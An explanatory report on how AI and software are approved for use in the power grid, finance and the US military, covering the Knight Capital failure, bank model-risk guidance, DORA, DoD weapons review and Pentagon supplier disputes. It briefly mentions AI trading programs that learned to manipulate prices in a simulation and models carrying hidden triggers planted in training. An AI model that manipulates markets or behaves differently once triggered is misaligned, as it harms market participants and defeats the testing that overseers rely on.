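Much of the United States already requires certificates for inverters that connect to the grid. These devices convert the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Among other things, the IEEE 1547 standard requires them to stay connected during brief disturbances and to stop feeding a line that has lost its normal supply, partly to protect repair crews.

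UL 1741 sets out how laboratories test inverters against these requirements. The process combines a release check with a connection check:

1. The manufacturer submits a product to an approved laboratory.
2. The laboratory simulates faults and measures how the inverter responds.
3. If the product passes, the manufacturer can sell it with the certification mark.
4. The owner or installer applies to the local utility, which checks the equipment and grants permission to operate it.

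Unlike AI evaluators, engineers who test inverters agree on what a safe response is and can measure it in volts, hertz and seconds.

A certified product can still behave wrongly if installers choose the wrong settings. Australia has a similar standard, and its energy market operator found that fewer than half of the small inverters installed in early 2022 had the correct settings. The laboratory had tested what the inverters could do, but installers had to set them up correctly on each roof. An AI system has many more settings that affect its behaviour, including its instructions, tools and permissions.

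Some larger installations also start running before the security regulator knows about them. In its 2026 audits, FERC found multiple solar, wind or battery sites in commercial operation above the size threshold before anyone had assessed their control systems under CIP-002. Some owners had not registered with NERC. Several had planned to register only after every phase of a project was complete, and one ran above the threshold for more than a year before registering, according to Ampyx Cyber. FERC's staff blamed misunderstanding or ignorance of the rules. There is no national count of such sites, but these cases show that even a power plant connected to a high-voltage line can go unregistered for months.

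In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, and cellular radios in some Chinese batteries. Such parts could let someone bypass a utility's firewall. The report relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. It did not establish that anyone had installed the parts for sabotage. A manufacturer might have added a radio for maintenance and failed to document it.

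The UL 1741 tests mainly measure electrical behaviour, so they would not necessarily have found these parts. IEEE 1547 requires a communication interface but leaves most cybersecurity questions to other documents. IEEE 1547.3 gives guidance on security, and UL 2941 offers a way to test it, but many buyers do not have to use either. To find a hidden radio, someone would have to open the inverter and compare its parts with the design.

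Remote access is a problem even when everyone knows about it. In November 2024, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. A manufacturer with such access could also add an AI model to an inverter's monitoring software without changing the electrical functions the laboratory tested.

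## What stops an unapproved model trading or moving money?

Laboratories test inverters before they are connected to the grid, but no American regulator tests trading programs before they reach a stock exchange. A 2010 rule instead makes brokers limit the orders they send, whatever software produced them. Banks have long reviewed their own models before using them, but American regulators' 2026 guidance on these reviews excludes the newest kinds of AI.

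### From a trading program to an exchange

US stock exchanges take orders only from their members, which are registered brokers or dealers. Anyone else's trading program has to go through one of these firms:

1. The program chooses a trade and sends an order to the broker.
2. The broker's computers identify the customer's account and check the order against its limits.
3. If the order passes, it goes to the exchange under the broker's own identifier.
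4. The exchange matches it with another trader's order and reports the trade.

Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers skip the second step and send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to every broker with direct access to an exchange, including those that share that access with customers.

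The rule requires two kinds of financial limit. One caps the total credit or capital at risk, for each customer and for the broker. The other blocks orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate an earlier order.

Suppose a broker limits a customer to $5 million in holdings and unfilled orders combined. The customer has used $4.8 million when its program sends an order for $300,000. The broker's computer rejects the order because the total would be $5.1 million. It would do the same whether the order came from a language model, a simple formula or a person.

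*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires brokers to give access only to people and accounts they have approved in advance. This connection check covers the account but not the software. An approved customer could replace its trading program with a downloaded model, and the rule would not require it to tell the broker.

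Every year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. According to *Market Access Rule*, a page from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, firms base this certification on periodic tests of their controls. FINRA also requires staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, but the United States does not license the trading programs themselves.

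### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

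The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

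Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the reused flag and started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

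Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers start Power Peg as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first brought under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

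### What would a certificate have caught?

A certificate for the new code would probably have been accurate, since the code worked on every server that received it.

| What went wrong | Could certifying the software have caught it? | Could a limit at the connection have stopped the losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving its counter | Only if the review covered code that Knight no longer used | Yes, by blocking the repeated orders |
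| A technician missed one server | Only if someone compared every server with the certified version | Yes, because the limit would apply to all eight servers |
| SMARS sent far more orders than it received | Probably not, because the new code did not do this | Yes, by comparing orders going out with those coming in |
| Staff removed the working code | No | Yes, because the faulty orders still could not leave |

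The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Comparing file hashes might also have worked, since the eighth server's files would not have matched the others. Both are checks on the installed system, and a software certificate would normally leave such checks to the user.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but no software blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. A person had to watch a screen that did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about a second.

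Such a limit also has to count unfilled orders, which Knight's position limits did not. Otherwise a fast program can send thousands of orders before the first few trades register.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year, but that was not enough. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed an annual certificate that mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. No outsider had to test the controls before Knight could keep trading.

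Properly built limits would be a strong defence against an unapproved AI model that went out of control in the same way, but a much weaker one against a model that trades badly or dishonestly in small amounts. A Wharton study found that AI programs trading with one another in a simulation could come to manipulate prices without communicating, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many programs could also sell at once in response to similar signals, even if each stayed within its broker's limits. The Bank of England is testing for this kind of "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

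### How banks approve their own models

Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default, to value investments and to spot money laundering. From 2011, US regulators set out how banks should control them in guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. It had three main parts:

- **Inventory.** The bank keeps a list of its models, including those still in development, with information about what each is for.
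- **Independent validation.** People who did not build the model, and have no stake in its approval, examine its theory and data and test its results.
- **Monitoring.** The bank keeps checking the model after approval. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank may need to adjust or replace it.

This comes closer to vetting a model than anything in the grid's security standards, because the validators check whether the model gives good answers. But the bank does the vetting itself, and it covers only models that somebody has put on the list.

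On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three main parts of the 2011 guidance but loosens them. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new version lets the timing vary. It also puts more weight on how rigorous validators' work is than on where they sit in the organisation.

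Validation still normally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use the model before validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance's biggest gap is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose an analyst in a large bank's treasury downloads a language model and connects it to software that moves spare cash between the bank's accounts each night. The guidance would cover a traditional statistical model that forecast how much cash each account needed, but not the AI agent that moved the money. The bank would have to decide which controls the agent needs. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance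 on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out many of the concerns about agents for themselves.

### What examiners look for in AI agents

One of the three regulators has since addressed agents. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners. The framework follows a recent executive order in using the term "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called AI.

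The framework ranks uses by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The treasury agent would therefore deserve close attention even if its model were small and old.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deploying an agent, a bank may document its purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may also record where the model came from and who is responsible for it.

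The framework sets no enforceable requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). An examiner who found the treasury agent could ask the bank about it, but to force a change would need to show that the agent was unsafe or broke a rule outside the framework.

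State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them small. In September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI, which examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that federal regulators have also been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Those questions suggest that the regulators lack a reliable list of the AI that banks use.

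### Permission to pay

The treasury agent would face more practical obstacles in the payment system. It would need an account with permission to create payments, and banks usually set a maximum amount for each account. Large payments normally need approval from a second employee. If an analyst gave the agent their own login, it could request a transfer but not approve one. This protection disappears if the bank also automates the second approval, or if the approver accepts whatever the agent proposes.

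These checks can also limit an intruder, although less reliably. In February 2016, hackers using stolen credentials sent 35 requests to move almost $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed stopped most of the requests, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. A rule about approved software would have made no difference, because the messages came through the proper network with valid credentials.

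According to Anand and colleagues, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike concluded that the person behind this autumn's hack of South Korean banks had probably used both Anthropic's Claude Code and a Chinese-developed agent. If so, controls that covered only open-weight models would have missed part of the attacker's toolkit.

### Europe writes the duties into law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and many other financial businesses since January 2025. It covers computer systems in general, so a bank cannot avoid it by arguing that an AI agent is not a "model". It therefore fits the treasury agent better than the American guidance does. It also fits better than the EU's AI Act, whose high-risk list includes credit scoring but not ordinary trading or payments.

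A European bank would have to list the agent in its records of computer systems. It would have to test, assess and approve the agent before installing it, then verify the result. Systems that support critical functions need testing at least once a year. If a failure caused a major incident, the bank would have to send its first report within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

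DORA also requires a register of all contracts for computer services, which supervisors can inspect. The register should show when a bank depends on a hosted model, but it may miss a downloaded one, because a bank that runs free weights on its own servers might have no service contract. An inspector would have to check the bank's other records, and the analyst might have left the model out of those.

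Supervisors can oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But DORA does not require an outside body to approve the agent in advance, so the bank decides whether it is safe enough, as Knight did with its router. Still, a European supervisor has firmer legal grounds for punishing a bank that skipped the tests.

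Separate EU trading rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulator, test their algorithms, check orders against limits before sending them, and be able to cancel all open orders at once. The ability to cancel all orders would have helped Knight.

### Britain relies on named managers

British regulators have so far preferred to apply existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it would hold senior managers responsible for what AI agents did, and would apply its duty to put customers' interests first, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A named manager at a British bank could therefore be held responsible for the treasury agent, even if they had never heard of it. That gives managers a reason to find out what their staff have installed.

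Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators in January 2026 for what it saw as a wait-and-see approach. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA's *The Mills Review* advised against rushing to write rules, but warned that the risks would shift from single firms to the whole system as AI moved from recommending actions to taking them.

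The FCA has since become more specific. In October 2026 it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how they carry out transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A month later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Identity would be a useful place to start, because a bank can't apply special limits to agents' payment requests unless it knows which requests come from agents.

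### How much autonomy do financial firms allow?

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results.

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
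|---|---|
| Have deployed agents of some kind | 80% |
| Use agents to support people's decisions | 80% |
| Let agents act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Let agents act, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Let agents act with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use or plan to use agents for any one sensitive task, such as trades or payments | 9% at most |

Even without a licensing law, most firms are therefore keeping agents away from trades and payments. 凤凰网财经 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. But coding agents are among the most common agents in the survey, and they can affect markets without placing an order. Knight's losses began with a software update, and an agent that wrote or installed such an update could cause a similar failure.

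Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported, so a fault at one of them could affect many banks.

Although 94% of the firms surveyed had company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Firms that do not recheck their systems may have outdated inventories. The survey probably also understates unapproved use, because a firm cannot report a model its managers don't know about.

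### Traders outside the regulated firms

Many businesses that trade have no duty to validate their models. A wealthy family's private investment company, for instance, can let a downloaded model choose every trade. Its brokers still impose limits, but each broker checks only the trades it handles. Archegos, a family investment company, collapsed in 2021 after building up huge positions through several banks, which together lost more than $10 billion. AI did not cause the collapse, but the case shows how a trader can stay within each bank's limits while its combined positions put all the banks at risk.

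Private individuals can do something similar on a smaller scale by connecting a downloaded model to the interface that many brokers offer for automated orders. The broker has checked the customer's identity but may know nothing about the model. If the model fails, it can lose the customer's savings and perhaps some money borrowed from the broker, but the broker's limits should prevent losses as large as Knight's.

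Decentralised finance has no broker to set a limit. People trade crypto-assets through programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. To take part, a model needs a private key (a secret number that authorises transactions) and enough money for the network's fee. The network checks that the key is valid and that the transaction follows the program's rules, but not who is trading. The market access rule covers only securities that trade on exchanges or similar systems.

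An AI agent with a small balance may still be able to do a lot of damage. A "flash loan" lets anyone borrow without collateral if they repay the money within the same transaction. In April 2022 an attacker used flash loans to borrow about $1 billion, took control of a vote at a project called Beanstalk, and used the vote to take the project's reserves. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. An AI agent could send the same kind of transaction without an account at any financial company.

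Regulated companies get involved again when someone tries to turn the proceeds into ordinary money. Many countries require crypto exchanges to identify their customers, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze stolen funds. Both measures can make a theft less profitable, but they take effect after the model has made the trade.

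## Do military approval rules keep unapproved AI out of defence systems?

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, examines the software, the weapon and the supplier separately, and different officials approve each one. A stockbroker, by contrast, checks a customer's orders and mostly ignores the software that generates them.

An air-defence officer at an American base might want a downloaded language model to read radar reports and rank incoming drones by threat. A gunner would then choose which to shoot down. The officer would need permission to run the model on a military network and a decision on whether the model had become part of a weapon. If a contractor supplied the model, the defence department would also have to be willing to buy from that company.

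### Permission to join the network

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a defence network. The officer's team would describe the system, rate the harm a breach could do, and add protections such as access limits and activity logs. An assessor would check the protections and scan for known flaws. The authorising official, usually a senior manager in the same service or agency, could then approve the system, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

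An authorization to operate (ATO) has traditionally lasted up to three years, and a significant change to the system triggers a new review. If the remaining risk is high, the authorizing official needs permission from the service's or agency's chief information officer to grant an ATO. In September 2025 the department announced a replacement process that relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring.

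These checks mainly concern security. An assessor could confirm that no outsider can read the drone rankings even if the model regularly ranks a flock of birds first. The ATO also covers a whole system, so a team might replace the model in it without a new review if the official considers the change minor.

A software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, partly addresses both problems. It requires each part of the department to set risk requirements for an AI capability, verify its performance before deployment and keep monitoring it, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Software teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test code. Staff may not enter non-public code or network designs into outside AI services the department has not approved. But each part of the department chooses its own performance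 requirements, so an overconfident team could set them too low.

### When does software become part of a weapon?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human input. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

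The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. It needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

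The officer's drone-ranking model would probably avoid the senior review because a gunner still picks each target. It might avoid the review even if it fired the interceptors itself, because the directive exempts weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they attack only objects and an operator can intervene. A version that targeted the people launching the drones would need approval. The exemption makes sense when a missile will arrive in seconds, but it also removes the most senior check where a model could misidentify a friendly aircraft and hit it. Ordinary weapons testing and legal review would still apply.

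The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the right level depends on the situation. It does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone but wait for an operator's decision because the company and the military chose to run them that way. Changing the operating procedure could therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without altering its model.

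Outsiders have little evidence of how well the senior review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports an official's confirmation that no part of the department had triggered the full process before the 2023 revision. That may mean nobody proposed a weapon that needed it, or that the exemptions covered every proposal. Officials later refused to name any weapon that had been through the revised process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required notice of waivers and annual reports on approvals, which should help its defence committees more than the public.

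### The directive is due for revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report based on the *Washington Post*.

The update could clarify how the directive treats software that recommends targets. Just Security finds it unclear how the definitions apply to AI agents that propose or carry out steps in an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, target selection and firing should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover the officer's ranking model before anyone connected it to a launcher. This change seems sensible, because a tired gunner who accepts every ranking is letting the model choose the targets.

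A Senate committee approved its own rules for autonomous weapons and AI on June 10 as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The committee emphasises human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Defense Department to "maximize uses" of these technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons, the kind the officer wants (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

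### Clearing the supplier

A contracting officer must check that a company can do the work and that the government has not barred it. Since November 2025 the US Defense Department has also been phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for its contractors. Depending on the contract, the company, an outside assessor it hires, or the government does the assessment. CMMC tests how well a company protects sensitive information, so a certified contractor could still sell a poor model.

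Separate laws let the department exclude a supplier as a security risk, but they do not require anyone to test the product. Under the main defence purchasing law, the secretary or the head of a military service decides after a risk assessment, and must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | Authority to operate | Weapons review | Supplier clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
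| Who decides? | An authorising official | Three senior officials, for weapons that are not exempt | The contracting officer; senior leaders for security exclusions |
| What do they examine? | Network security | Performance in realistic conditions, safety and legality | The company's record, security and ownership |
| What reopens the decision? | A significant change, or expiry | A substantial change in algorithms, mission, setting, targets or countermeasures | A new contract, an expired certificate or a new security concern |
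| Who can relax it? | The official can accept risk, with the chief information officer's permission if it is high | The deputy secretary, except for the legal review | Depends on the rule; agency heads can grant some exceptions |

An officer who downloads a free model may avoid the checks in the last column because there is no contract to review, which leaves the authority to operate (ATO) as the main barrier.

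### What Congress requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the department to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. It also required the department to bar contractors from using this AI on defence contracts, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban can extend to other companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The military therefore already has a rule like the one the House chairmen want for sensitive civilian infrastructure.

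The same act ordered a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, covering threats such as tampering with models and hidden instructions in their inputs. It also called for security standards for AI contractors, which the department could build into existing schemes such as CMMC.

The act's model assessments come closest to a common approval standard. Congress gave the department until June 2026 to form an assessment team, until June 2027 to write a common method, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A model the military starts using in December 2026 could therefore be in service for a year before anyone applies the common method to it.

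### Does the 2024 framework still apply?

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) classified military and intelligence AI by its use. It banned some uses, and agencies could not remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight.

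The framework classed other uses as "high-impact", including tracking people in real time by their faces or other biometrics for military action, and operating malicious software that used AI to rewrite its own code and could damage critical infrastructure. It left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its risks and test it in realistic conditions. An independent reviewer had to evaluate the system where feasible. The agency also had to train the system's operators and keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, but had to report the waiver to the head of the department within three days. Each department had to publish its total number of waivers every year.

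The framework almost certainly no longer applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, rescinded the memorandum that had created the framework, along with "associated guidance". NSPM-11 did not name the framework, but "associated guidance" would mean little if it excluded the main guidance document.

NSPM-11 called for a replacement policy within 90 days, standard testing methods within 120 days and a classified annex. Some of the old prohibitions also have another legal basis, such as constitutional limits on surveillance. But withdrawing the framework ended its requirement to publish the number of waivers, which was one of the few ways outsiders could see how often agencies skipped a safeguard.

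### A supplier excluded without a failed test

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

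The department had used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling meant the department could keep removing Claude from its systems.

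The majority was concerned about what the company might do to a future version of Claude, which no test of the current version could show. A power company would be wrong to treat the designation as a finding that Claude was unreliable, or to treat another company's place on the Pentagon's supplier list as evidence that its model was safe.

NSPM-11 turns the concern about supplier control into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The rule on changes helps safety whatever one thinks of the dispute, because a supplier's unannounced update could invalidate months of testing.

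### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's first AI inventory in 2022. The inventory listed 685 projects but left out classified ones and those funded from operating budgets. A free model on an officer's computer might not appear in any budget. In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

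The department's inspector general has found gaps in controls on ordinary technology. In 2019 it reported that Army and Air Force staff had used government purchase cards to buy at least $32.8 million of equipment with known security risks, including Lenovo computers and Lexmark printers. In 2023 it found unauthorised apps on official phones, partly because some parts of the department let staff download any app from public app stores. Neither audit was about AI, but staff could get an unapproved model in the same ways.

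DeepSeek was a more direct test of the network controls. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff had connected to DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days before the department began blocking access. Staff could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an authorised American platform that did not send their questions to China. The network block worked, but slowly, and the approval of Ask Sage had let in a model that Congress would ban less than a year later.

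The Army gave soldiers a prototype of a new battlefield command network before a security review found serious problems with it. An internal Army memo from September 2025 rated this early version, built by Anduril, Palantir and others, as "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw which data or confirm that the software was secure. One outside application had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment. The Army and the companies said they had since dealt with the problems.

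Formal approval does not prove that a system is secure either. In 2018, GAO reported that between 2012 and 2017 testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined, often using simple tools. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day.

### Thirty days for a new model

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to aim to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that could waive requirements not set by law, including some for network approval and testing. In his strategy, he accepted imperfect AI as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

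Commanders have good reasons to want fast approval. Drone makers change their software in weeks, so a drone defence that takes two years to approve may be useless when it arrives. Slow approval also encourages staff to use unapproved tools. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, gives staff an approved alternative to public chatbots.

Evaluators need time because rare errors take many trials to find. To be 95% confident that the drone-ranking model makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 100 attacks, evaluators would need about 300 realistic trials with no serious mistakes. For 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. At 20 live trials a day, the first set would take 15 days and the second five months, by which time the department would want several newer models.

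Simulated attacks are much faster, and testers could rerun the same recordings on every new version overnight. But a simulation leaves out whatever its designers did not think of, such as an unfamiliar drone or a dirty sensor. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees weapons testing to 46 people, roughly half its previous size, leaving fewer people to decide whether a quick test was good enough.

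Observers disagree about how far NSPM-11 favours speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and the June executive order on frontier models together as more cautious than the administration's approach in 2025. The memorandum's deadlines fit the first reading better, because agencies had the same 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models as to submit standard methods for testing them.

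Thirty days seems reasonable for a model that drafts supply reports, since someone can correct a report the next morning. It is too short for a model that ranks drones, unless the new version differs only slightly from a well-tested earlier one.

### The case for weights the military can keep

The military can avoid some of the supplier problem by holding the weights itself. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models give a government more control than hosted ones, because no supplier can withdraw them or change their terms of use. The air-defence officer has a simpler reason to want a local copy, because an enemy could cut off a model hosted elsewhere by jamming the base's communications.

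Grogan's case is one-sided. A supplier of a closed model can also install a copy on the military's own computers, under a contract that forbids changes without approval. Engineers can inspect open weights, but they cannot read them like ordinary code. A model might behave well in every test and then respond to a hidden trigger that someone planted during training.

The ban on Chinese models also narrows the choice, because American open models trail the best Chinese ones. That may matter little for ranking drones, because the task is narrow and the military could retrain a smaller model on its own radar data. It would matter more for finding flaws in software.

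Offline models also make approval harder to enforce. If a unit copied an unapproved model onto a disconnected laptop, someone would have to inspect the machine to find it, as with the substation server.

### Contractors, spies and enemies

The rules are weaker inside the companies that build weapons. An engineer at a subcontractor might use an unapproved coding model to write part of an interceptor's guidance software. The engineer's computer is not on a defence network, so it needs no ATO, and CMMC covers only whether the company protects sensitive information. The September instruction calls for a record of the models used to write the software, but that record depends on what the subcontractor reports, and the subcontractor may not know exactly which model it used. For example, Cursor's users did not at first know that its Composer 2 model was based on a Chinese one.

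Some government uses also fall outside the weapons directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, so an AI agent that the military built to break into an enemy's power grid would need other approvals, but not the senior review for autonomous weapons.

Foreign forces follow their own rules, and no binding treaty restricts their use of autonomous weapons. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete draft passages that would have required AI weapons to work predictably and people to review the targets that AI chose, according to 谭. In February 2025, Russia had deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. If a V2U flew towards the American base, the officer would have to stop it with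 whatever software the Pentagon had approved by then.

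## Does a certificate show that an AI system is safe to connect?

Military reviews, bank validations and European self-assessments all end with somebody signing a statement that a system is good enough to use. A certificate lets other organisations rely on that statement without repeating the tests. Suppose a supplier offers a utility an AI system that recommends which circuit breakers to open and close. The supplier shows the utility's engineers certificates for the model, the complete system and the supplier's own procedures.

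### What did the certifier examine?

A certificate for a model covers one fixed set of weights, but those weights may behave differently in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released one model in two forms in September 2026. Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted users, has looser safeguards. A certificate for the weights would apply to both, although an intruder would find Mythos far more useful.

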